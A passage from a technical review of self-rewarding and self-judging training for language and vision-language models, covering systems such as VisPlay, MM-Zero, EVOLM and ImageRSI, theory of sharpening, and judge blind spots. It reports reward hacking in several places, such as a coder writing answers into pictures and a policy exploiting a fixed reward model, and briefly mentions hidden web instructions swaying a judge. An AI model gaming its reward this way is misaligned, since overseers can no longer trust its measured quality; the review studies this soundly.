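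The questioner trains first, while the solver stays frozen. Let *c* be the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The questioner's reward for a properly formatted question is

*r* = max(0, 1 − |2*c* − 1| − *λ* · *n*/*G*)

where *G* is the number of questions written for the image, *n* is how many of them belong to the same group of similarly worded questions, and *λ* sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose the question is how many apples are in the bowl. If five of the solver's ten answers are "six" and no other answer is as common, *c* is 0.5 and the question earns 1 before the penalty. If nine answers are "six", it earns 0.2.

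The reward therefore favours questions on which the solver is split. Such a question may be usefully hard, but it may also be ambiguous or badly written. One of the harder second-round questions that He and colleagues show can be answered without the X-ray, because it gives one lobe of a lung a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, then asks for the difference.

Next, the questioner freezes and the solver trains. The method keeps only questions with *c* between 0.25 and 0.75. The solver gets a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO makes the rewarded answers more probable. The two copies then start another round.

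Dropping questions on which the solver's answers nearly all agree makes training more informative, but it also removes the questions whose answers are probably most reliable. When the most common answer is wrong, the solver gets no reward for a correct answer. Another model, ChatGLM-Flash, estimated that 72% of the self-generated answers were correct in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third. He and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions and acknowledge that they cannot definitively verify the data.

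The solver's accuracy on the first round's questions still rose, from 39.0% before training to 49.0% after three rounds. *RLSR* (2025) found a similar result in a text-only experiment. Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own solutions to integration problems, accepting about 10% of the wrong ones and rejecting about 10% of the right ones. Training on these verdicts steadily improved its results, which the researchers checked against known solutions. Part of the improvement was only apparent, because the checker could not read the format the model used at first.

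### How much VisPlay improved its models

He and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks. They report that average scores rose over three rounds from 30.6% to 47.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.4% to 48.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 43.6% to 45.7% for MiMo-VL-7B. Several of these averages do not match the seven scores listed beside them, so the table below gives the plain averages of those scores. Its second column shows a version in which the solver trained on questions from an untrained questioner.

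| Model | Before training | Untrained questioner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

Both Qwen models still improve a great deal, but the MiMo model ends about a point below where it started. For the 7B Qwen model, using an untrained questioner produced more than half of the final gain and gave better results than the first two rounds of the full method. This is not apparent from the original average for that version, 38.3%.

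One benchmark, HallusionBench, also has a large effect on the averages. It uses yes-or-no questions to test whether a model invents or misreads what is in an image. The 3B model's score rose from 32.8% to 91.8% in one round. Since guessing should give about 50%, the low starting score suggests that many answers were unusable for some reason other than misreading the image, such as their format. On the other six benchmarks, the average score rose from 29.8% to 41.9% for the 3B model, from 36.0% to 42.9% for the 7B model, and from 46.6% to 47.5% for the MiMo model.

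HallusionBench affects the comparison with human labels even more. He and colleagues trained the same Qwen models on the human-written questions and answers that came with the images. In their averages, the self-trained 3B model about matched the human-trained one (47.3% to 47.1%), while the self-trained 7B model scored lower than its human-trained counterpart (48.6% to 50.7%). Without HallusionBench, the human-trained models led by 1.8 points at 3B and 5.2 points at 7B.

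The benchmarks have known answers, though a language model decided whether each response matched them. The scores show that the Qwen models got better at these tests, but part of the improvement may be in how they present their answers.

### A model that also draws the pictures

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Zero*, removed the outside images as well. They made three copies of a VLM and trained them in turn. A proposer describes a picture and writes an easy question with its answer, plus a hard question without one. A coder writes a program that draws the picture. A solver answers both questions. The main part of the proposer's reward, averaged over several attempts at drawing the picture, is

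min(*s*, 0.5) + min(*c*, 1 − *c*)

where *s* is the share of the solver's answers to the easy question that match the proposer's, and *c* is the share of its answers to the hard question that agree with the most common one. A failed drawing counts as zero. As in VisPlay, the solver then trains on its own most common answers to the hard questions.

Running the program provides an outside check only on whether the code produces a picture. The solver judges whether the picture fits its description, using the easy question, and nothing checks the answer to the hard question.

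Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over three rounds. After two more rounds, it was 54.5% according to the paper's results table, but 56.6% according to its text. The benchmarks again had known answers, and a language model checked the responses against them.

The gains depended on details of the reward. When Li, Du and colleagues removed the 0.5 cap on *s*, the coder increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures, which made the easy questions trivial, and the average reached only 52.3%. When they removed a penalty for repeating the same type of picture, the average fell to 49.4% by the third round, below its starting point. In the samples they inspected, the pictures had narrowed to a few easily drawn types, such as histograms. The loop used no human answers, but people still had to notice these failures and adjust the reward.

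Such results also depend heavily on the test set-up. The paper reports that the untrained MiMo model scores 57.3% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and 55.0% on HallusionBench. *VisPlay*, which shares several authors with the paper, reports 30.2% and 87.2% for the same model. Differences this large make small gains hard to interpret across papers, which is a reason to compare results only within one paper.

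### Whether the judge should change during training

In the loops described so far, the judge changes whenever the model does, usually once per round. It may improve along with the model, as Lin and colleagues hoped, but its standards can also shift, so that it accepts an answer it would have rejected a round earlier. A fixed judge applies the same standard throughout but cannot learn to recognise new kinds of mistakes. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a text-only system that uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge to keep the feedback stable.

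Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared the two options directly, also with text. Their judge describes in words what an answer lacks. A separate model converts the answer and the critique into vectors *S*₁ and *S*₂, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (*S*₁ · *S*₂) / (‖*S*₁‖ ‖*S*₂‖)

An answer with nothing missing gets 1. The idea is that a critique full of new material will point in a different direction from the answer. The measure is rough because a critique can describe a serious fault in much the same words as the answer.

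In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on freshly written answers. The judge was either a frozen copy of the starting model or the model in training, which changed with every update. GPT-4o mini then compared 1,000 answers from each trained model with answers from the original model. The model trained with the frozen judge won 52.0% of the time, and the one trained with the changing judge won 51.3%. Training with a judge that gave ordinary numerical ratings produced a win rate of 50.1%, and training with random verdicts produced 49.9%.

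None of these differences was statistically significant. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than twice the gap between the fixed and moving judges. Training loss fell further with the fixed judge (by 0.0059) than with the moving one (by 0.0033). Stranges and Yang suggest that a moving judge gives the model an unstable target. That fits the loss figures, but a lower loss shows only that the model learned to follow its judge more closely. Neither version clearly beat the original model, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of judge produces better answers.

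### Changing the criteria and keeping the judge

A system can also change the judge's grading criteria without changing the judge. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write grading criteria for each one. The judge, a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed frozen throughout and used these criteria to score each answer between 0 and 1.

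Training alternates every 50 steps. First, the model learns to write answers that score well under its current criteria. Then it learns to write criteria *r* that help the judge *J* tell a better answer *a*⁺ to question *q* from a worse answer *a*⁻:

reward for criteria = 0.7 × [*J*(*q*, *r*, *a*⁺) − *J*(*q*, *r*, *a*⁻)] + 0.3 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the criteria are in a format that the judge can read and 0 otherwise.

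The method needs no human to decide which answer is better. Its best-performing version treats a current answer, *a*⁺, as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, *a*⁻. But if training has made the answers longer and no more accurate, the criteria that best separate new from old will reward length.

The criteria became more concrete over time. The share that contained specific expected values rose to 19.3%, from 6.9% when the untrained model wrote them. For one maths problem, the criteria stated an expected area of 144, so the small judge only had to look for that number. This makes grading much easier, but the expected values come from the model itself. If it gets the area wrong, the judge will reward answers that make the same mistake.

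The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. Using criteria from the untrained Qwen3-8B gave 67.5%, and training the criteria first and then freezing them gave up to 68.3%. Most of the benchmarks have known answers or run the model's code, so outside checks support the result. But the entire advantage over untrained criteria came from the two coding benchmarks. On the other ten, trained criteria averaged 67.7% and untrained criteria 67.8%.

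The one-point lead over frozen criteria is also weak evidence for letting the criteria change, because alternating every 100 steps instead of every 50 lowered the average to 68.7% and removed more than half the lead. Larger judges did not reliably help either. Judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0%, although the three larger ones were much more accurate on a standard test for judges.

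Training with a conventional fixed judge produced far worse results. Skywork-RM-V2, which converts each answer directly into a single score, picked the better answer 86.4% of the time on that same test, compared with 46.0% for the small judge with trained criteria, but training on its scores gave an average of only 59.7%. Li, Xin and colleagues think the model being trained learned to exploit weaknesses in the fixed scores. Their own judge was also frozen, so the result favours changing criteria over this particular scoring model but is not evidence against all fixed judges.

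### Updating the judge between rounds

In *ImageRSI*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates images from written requests. They kept its judge fixed while it scored images and updated it afterwards. The judge scores each image on how well it follows the request, factual accuracy, visible defects, appearance and physical plausibility. If the image fails, the judge identifies the defects, the system rewrites the prompt, and the image generator produces a new image, up to twice. The generator's weights never change.

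The images then become training material for the next version of the judge. Han and colleagues take the target scores and reasons from another model, the teacher, rather than treating the old judge's approval as proof that an image is good. The judge first learns to imitate the teacher's scores and reasons, then trains with GRPO. Its reward depends on how closely its scores match the teacher's and on whether the image and the request support its criticisms. The judge receives a heavy penalty for accepting an image that the teacher rated very poorly for accuracy or for following the request.

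On MindBench, a set of 500 image requests, an image passes only if Gemini 3.1 Pro finds that it meets every item on a checklist. The pass rate was 38.6% with an untrained Qwen3.8-27B as judge, 44.2% with GPT-6 Astra, and 48.2% with the fully trained judge. Gemini can make mistakes, but it is separate from both the judge and the generator, and its verdicts never entered the loop.

The gain of 9.6 points amounts to 48 more requests and is the clearest evidence here that improving a judge can improve the output it evaluates. It is weaker evidence for self-judging, because the judge learned from a teacher model and a different model made the images. Han and colleagues proposed repeating the cycle of collection and training but did not run it, so whether a second updated judge would improve on the first is untested.

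None of these eight systems checks its training answers against independently known ones while the loop runs. Outside information enters before the loop, through a teacher model, or in the final tests.

| System | Who judges | What training updates | Where correct answers enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Rewarding Language Models* | The current model | The model, each round | Human answers and rankings, before the loop |
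| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The current model | The model, each round; its judging directly in rounds 1 and 2 | Human rankings, before the loop |
| *ISR-DPO* | The current model, using its own description of the video | The model, each round | Existing preference data, before the loop; reference answers in tests |
| *VisPlay* | A vote among the solver's answers | Questioner, then solver | Tests only |
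| *MM-Zero* | A vote among the solver's answers | Proposer, coder and solver in turn | Tests only; running the code shows whether a picture appears |
| *What Is Missing* | The frozen starting model, or the current model | The model, and with it the moving judge | Nowhere; GPT-4o mini compares final answers |
| *EVOLM* | A small frozen model, using criteria from the model in training | Answers and criteria, alternating every 50 steps | Tests only |
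| *ImageRSI* | A separate judge, fixed during each task | The judge, between collection rounds | Teacher scores stand in for them in judge training; checklists in tests |

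## Why a model's verdict might be better than its answer

Training without an outside check can improve a model only if its verdicts are in some way better than its answers. Researchers give three reasons for wanting to train this way: people may be unable to grade very capable models, human labels go out of date, and a judge that keeps learning can keep up with a model whose answers change. These reasons don't explain why the verdicts would be better than the answers, so supporters also argue that checking an answer can be easier than producing it.

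### When people cannot grade the answers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the limits of human evaluators may hold back models meant to exceed human ability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that reliable answer keys become harder to obtain as models reach expert level. People already struggled to compare pairs of long text answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), where annotators found it too hard to track small details across so many subjects.

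A lack of competent human judges doesn't make the model a competent judge. Some outside checks need no expert, such as running a program's tests. People who cannot rank two long answers may still notice that one is wrong, and telling the model so can help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into answers, then asked it and the smaller Qwen3-8B to improve them. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the errors unaided and 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong. For the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 86.3% and 89.7%. This feedback came from the model that had inserted the errors, so it was more dependable than complaints from real users.

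### Labels that go out of date

Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid preference labels that describe older models' mistakes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, point out that training data can also be too advanced for a model. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older VLM, on detailed image descriptions by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA then invented more objects in its captions and did worse on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image. Its POPE score fell further with more training data. They argue that LLaVA could not see the small details in the descriptions and learned to guess.

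The best reply to the argument that labels go out of date is that only some do. Preferences between old answers go out of date, but a list of the objects in a photograph, such as apples and a blue mug, stays correct and can be used to check any future caption. Chen and colleagues use such lists in their own training method, which withholds part of the reward from captions that mention an absent object. The argument about outdated labels therefore supports collecting facts about images at least as much as it supports self-judging.

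### A judge that changes with the model

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired text models of different sizes as answer-writers and judges. A fixed judge's verdicts helped less in selecting answers as the answer-writer became stronger, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. A judge that improves at the same pace as the answer-writer might avoid this.

The main counterargument, from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Updating a model may also change its answers more than its verdicts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight text models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then retrained them on different answers. The models gave the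 new cure when asked for it, but accepted both the new cure and the old one when asked to check a proposed cure. A self-judge with this problem would keep approving mistakes that the model had stopped making.

### Why checking might be easier

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Davidson and colleagues separate factual, computational and aesthetic cases. In the factual case, people often recognise a name they cannot recall. In the computational case, checking a completed Sudoku grid takes much less work than solving the puzzle. In the aesthetic case, a reader can prefer one piece of prose to another without being able to write either.

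Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none, but answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock in the image. They suggest that a model writing a long description increasingly relies on what usually comes next in text, and that it does this less when asked a direct question.

In a test of this effect, LLaVA described 500 photographs and was then asked about each object it had invented. Deleting the objects it denied lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%. Invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned, which implies that the model denied about 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest.

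The experiment did not include questions about the real objects in the captions. If the model had denied 39% of those too, its verdicts would have been worthless. That is unlikely, since LLaVA-1.5 scores well on POPE, which also includes questions about objects that are present. But the experiment alone cannot show how much the model would gain by checking every object it mentions.

### How much a verdict adds

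Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and as a judge it accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so two in three accepted answers are right. For a model with accuracy *a*, true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*:

share of accepted answers that are right = *a* × *t* / (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

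If *t* and *f* are equal, this reduces to *a*. The judge has then gained nothing, however strict it is.

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the gain in accuracy from selecting or reweighting answers by the judge's verdicts. In the example, the gap is 66.7% − 50%, or 16.7 points. They also use a relative gap, which divides this gain by the largest gain possible, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one point. In the example, the relative gap is one third.

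Training benefits only if the model sometimes answers the same question correctly and sometimes incorrectly. If it always got the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, two in three accepted answers would still be right, but only because more easy questions than hard ones had passed the filter. The model would have no correct answers to the hard questions to learn from. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 128 answers to each question and comparing them with one another.

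Other papers define the gap differently. One common measure is a model's accuracy at checking minus its accuracy at answering. This can mislead, because a model that answers correctly 10% of the time could reject all its own answers and still give 90% correct verdicts. Davidson and colleagues' main measure corrects for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts a gap whenever choosing among several answers beats giving one, even if the model chooses by majority vote, which involves no separate act of checking.

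Davidson and colleagues also measured these rates for GPT-5.4, a widely used model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores, as in the example, but only 12% of false ones. If it accepted its own mistakes at the same 12% rate, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right. But the researchers supplied the false scores, and the model would probably accept more of its own mistakes, since those are answers it rates as plausible.

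### Where models show a gap

A task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues gave text models four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting answers by its own verdicts raised that share by 17.0 points. Qwen2-7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing. On trivia questions, models of every size gained less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking adds little.

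Davidson and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Their models could recognise the invented facts before they could recall them, and recognition held up better when training moved on to other material. In most models the gap between recognition and recall closed with enough exposure, so it may matter mainly for half-learned facts. The two studies also tested different abilities, since Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues' models judged statements supplied by the researchers.

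Evidence from VLMs is mixed. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 754 geometry questions with diagrams to five VLMs trained with reinforcement learning. They compared a single answer with one chosen from several, either by majority vote or by asking the model to pick the best. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Own pick, with image | Own pick, without image |
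|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Four of the five models did better with voting than with their own pick, and three did worse with their own pick than with a single answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that VLMs make poor use of images when checking answers, because the models judged better without them. In this table, only the two VLAA-Thinker models judged better without images.

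In *When to Rethink* (2026), InternVL3 models judged answers from Qwen2.5-VL and either accepted them or sent them back for another attempt. This improved accuracy on three visual benchmarks, and larger judges generally helped more. Because the judge was a separate model, the experiment supports checking answers but doesn't show that a VLM can check its own.

### Concentrating on answers the model already prefers

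If a model already produces some right answers, training can make them more frequent without teaching it any new facts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening: training that moves a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. For a prompt *x*, the sharpened model aims to give

the answer *y* with the highest *r*(*y* | *x*)

where *r* is a score computed from the original model. The simplest choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole answer.

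A language model can fail to give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one piece of text at a time and a likely first word can lead to an unlikely answer. Finding the most probable complete answer may take an impractical amount of searching, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Checking is therefore easier than producing, even for a judge that scores answers only by their probability. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each prompt and kept the most probable. Across seven text models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than always choosing the most likely next piece of text.

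He, Zuo and colleagues argue that every method that rewards a text model for confidence or for agreement among its answers, including majority voting, sharpens the preferences the model started with. Sharpening helps only when the answers a model prefers tend to be right. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell. When it fell depended largely on the starting model, although training on small datasets could prevent the decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes the same pattern with majority-vote labels, which became less accurate before performance collapsed. Excluding the wrong labels kept training stable, but identifying them required knowing the correct answers.

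### What the self-rewarding theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues extend the theory of sharpening to repeated rounds. In round *t*, the model π*ₜ* writes *n* pairs of answers and scores each by its own log-probability:

*rₜ*(*y* | *x*) = log π*ₜ*(*y* | *x*)

An update similar to DPO then makes high-scoring answers more probable while keeping the new model close to the old one. To measure how unsure the starting model is, Fu and colleagues use

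κ₀ = the average over prompts of 1 / π₀(*y*\* | *x*)

where *y*\* is the model's most probable answer. A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has a κ₀ of 2; at 1%, κ₀ is 100. One theorem shows that a single round can fail when κ₀ is large relative to *n*: in the hardest cases, no self-rewarding algorithm can reliably make the model confident.

The main theorem covers *T* rounds. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

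[1 / (γ δ √*n*)] × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)]

The theorem assumes that the model being trained can represent the ideal result of the update. It also assumes that, on every prompt in every round, the favourite answer has probability at least *c* and the logarithm of its lead over the runner-up is at least γ. Because these conditions must also hold in later rounds, the theorem assumes part of the stability it is meant to explain.

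Fu and colleagues argue that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start because the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with more rounds. But *c* also applies to the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*, and the shrinking term is never larger than the constant term. Under the theorem's definitions, extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns confidence, not correctness. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to the answer with the invented reading glasses, 40% to the accurate answer and 10% to a third. If the update gives equal weight to the reward and to staying close to the old model, each round ideally squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. After three rounds, the false answer has a probability of 86% and the accurate one 14%. By the theorem's measure, training is going well. If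 the accurate answer had started at 50% and the false one at 40%, the same updates would have made the model more accurate.

The theorem's reward, a log-probability, also differs from the written scores in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A written verdict can contradict the model's most probable answer, as when LLaVA described a clock and then said there wasn't one. A log-probability always ranks the most probable answer first, so the theorem does not cover the kind of checking that would catch such a mistake.

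### Why a verdict adds no facts

Written verdicts face an objection of their own: a verdict computed from the same weights and the same image contains no new facts about the world. Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality. If *W* is a fact about the scene, *X* the image and prompt, θ the model's weights and *V* the verdict, then

*I*(*W*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*, θ)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Huang and colleagues accept this limit but reply that a model may contain knowledge that it fails to use when answering. Sudoku supports them. The puzzle already determines its solution, so checking a grid adds no facts, yet Qwen2-72B's checks still caught errors. The objection sets a ceiling on improvement but leaves room for a model to use what it has more effectively.

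The room for improvement can run out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own selected answers to school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It took about as many rounds with 72 billion parameters as with seven billion. The chance of finding a right answer among many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers they seldom gave.

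What a VLM takes in from an image may limit how well it can judge its own answers. The model converts a photograph into a limited set of numbers before reasoning about it. If those numbers do not distinguish reading glasses from a reflection on the table, the model cannot determine which is there by judging its answer from the same numbers.

### Judging answers the model could not improve

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a text model's limits in writing answers also limit its ability to judge them. They had Gemini 3 Flash damage answers to 500 difficult queries in four ways, such as reversing cause and effect or removing an essential detail. Qwen3-8B then wrote two repairs of each damaged answer, one with feedback explaining the fix and one without. Another model, given the correct fix in its prompt, judged which repairs worked, and its judgments agreed well with human checks. The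 researchers kept only the pairs in which the repair written with feedback worked and the other did not, so they knew which repair was better.

Gemini 3 Flash then judged these pairs. It chose the successful repair 87.7% of the time on queries where it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it needed feedback. Some of the drop may be because harder queries are difficult both to repair and to judge. The 72.2% is still some evidence for self-judging, since the model could often recognise a repair it failed to produce unaided.

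Gemini 3 Flash did much worse on its own repairs. When only its repair with feedback had worked, it chose that repair 54.4% of the time, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did about the same, at 54.6%. On Qwen3-8B's repairs, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 67.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 81%. A stronger judge helped with the weaker model's errors but not with those of a model closer to its own ability.

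### Checks that bring in something new

A judge can assess an answer better if it has material that the answer-writer lacked or failed to use. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give a text-only example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources did not include the cost. A judge that received only this answer found no fault in three attempts. The judge flagged the answer when its prompt also included the source passages, where it found a price per square foot.

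Across three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold, access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. On one benchmark, their balanced accuracy was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it, where guessing gives 50%. When a system revised its work using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When it was told to revise without feedback, it met 87%.

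You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, review judges that run checks of this kind before deciding. Some follow a fixed procedure, while others use each result to choose the next check. Among 34 judges with tools, code execution and search were the most common. Several kinds of check can help a judge:

| Check | What the judge gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web or a document collection | Facts missing from the prompt and the model's weights | The source is unreliable or irrelevant |
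| Running code or a solver | A calculation or test result that does not depend on the model's own reasoning | The test misses the error or checks the wrong thing |
| Cropping and enlarging part of an image | Detail that the model missed in the full view | The judge picks the wrong region or misreads it |
| Extracting text from an image | Wording it can compare with the answer | The tool misreads the text |
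| Inspecting files or a running program | Evidence of whether an action worked | The check itself changes something |

Search and inspection can supply facts that were absent from the original material. Enlarging the kitchen table in the photograph adds no new information, but it may let the VLM encode the disputed object in more detail, which a second verdict on the full image would not. Similarly, running code replaces unreliable reasoning with a dependable calculation. A debate between copies of one model neither adds facts nor improves how the model processes them, unless one of the copies runs a check.

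On standard text benchmarks, judges that run checks have no consistent advantage. You et al. found that TIR-Judge-8B, which uses code while judging, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.9% for the best judge that relied on reasoning alone. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, slightly below the best reasoning judge at 67.7%. Most of the other judges that ran checks did worse. The underlying models differed, and many of the response pairs need no outside evidence, so the comparison is a weak test of what tools add when evidence is missing.

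Each extra step takes time and can introduce an error. A judge may check the wrong claim or misunderstand a result, and its verdict can then look better supported than it is. Search also exposes the judge to web pages with hidden instructions, which could change its verdict.

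## Visual errors that judges fail to see

Enlarging part of a photograph can help a judge because a VLM works from an encoded version of the image. A vision encoder divides the photograph into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. An adapter translates these into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model processes them along with the question. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) explains that LLaVA, for example, uses a trained adapter to connect an existing encoder, CLIP, to a language model.

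For an encoder *E*, an adapter *A* and a language model *L*, the answer to question *q* about image *I* is

answer = *L*(*A*(*E*(*I*)), *q*)

If *E*(*I*₁) = *E*(*I*₂), the language model gets the same input for both images and can't tell them apart. If one shows reading glasses and the other only a reflection, a judge that accepts "there are reading glasses" for the first will accept it for the second too. A larger language model or more reasoning doesn't fix this.

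*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) generalizes this argument. It sorts all possible inputs into cells. If *P*(*s*) is what a system perceives of input *s*, then *s* and *s*′ share a cell when *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′), and the system cannot tell them apart. Anything the system computes from *P*, including a verdict, is the same for every input in a cell. If no single verdict is right for both *s* and *s*′, the system must get at least one of them wrong.

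A model that can't distinguish two photographs would give the same report on each, so it can't find this blind spot by examining them one at a time. Adding another judge helps the group distinguish more images only if the new judge can tell apart a pair that all the others confuse. Extra votes from the same model don't help, because random sampling may vary its verdicts, but the chance of each verdict is the same for both photographs.

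The theory treats two inputs as either identical or different to a system. Real encoders rarely produce exactly the same numbers for two photographs, so a small difference may remain that the language model may or may not be able to use.

### Photographs that encoders confuse

To find such cases, *Eyes Wide Shut?* compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. It looked for pairs of photographs with very similar CLIP encodings (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different DINOv2 encodings (below 0.6). It then selected 150 of these pairs and posed a simple question about each difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

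People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for both photographs in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below that. GPT-4V scored higher, but still more than 50 points below people.

The differences fell into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger encoders of the same general kind, trained on more data, improved on only two: colour and appearance, and state and condition. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the idea that a VLM inherits its encoder's weaknesses, though nine types are few for a correlation, and some may also be hard for the language model.

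A judge that shares an encoder with the model it grades will therefore tend to miss the same details, and training only the language model on the judge's verdicts cannot restore what the encoder lost. A judge with a different encoder might catch these errors. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, adding DINOv2's output to LLaVA improved its answers to visual questions, although simply blending the two encodings made the model worse at following instructions.

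These models are old, and newer encoders may separate many of the pairs. Similar encodings also don't prove that a detail is lost. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) tested models on other visibly different images that CLIP encodes almost alike, using questions that ranged from yes-or-no to requests for a description. Models could describe a difference correctly and still fail a yes-or-no question about it. If a model describes a detail correctly, its encoder must have preserved that detail.

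### Evidence that reaches the judge but doesn't change the verdict

A judge can also receive the relevant detail and give it too little weight. To test this, Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, used 1,804 examples and had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10 before and after nine kinds of change to the input. Five should lower the score: removing the image, the question or both, and replacing the image or the question with an unrelated one. The other four, such as adding a caption to the question or making cosmetic changes to the image, should make no difference.

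For the first five, they measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* the new one, the measure is the average of

max(0, *y* − *ŷ*) / (*y* − 1)

A result of 1 means that every score fell to the minimum, and 0 means that none fell.

| Judge | Image replaced by a black one | Image replaced by an unrelated one | Image and question both removed |
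|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that scored 9 with the photograph would still score about 7.5 with a black image. Judges detected a mismatched question far more reliably, averaging 0.98. They evidently compared the answer with the question, but many did much less to compare it with the image. LLaVA-Critic, which was trained specifically for judging, did no better than general-purpose models, and its 72B version reacted less to missing or mismatched images than its 7B version.

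The test didn't let judges decline to give a score, which is arguably the right response to a black image. When Lee and colleagues added this option for three judges, the judges declined in only 7 to 26% of cases, and in the rest they reacted even less to missing inputs. Telling the judges to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped somewhat, raising the overall reliability score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 0.66 to 0.73 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.61 to 0.65.

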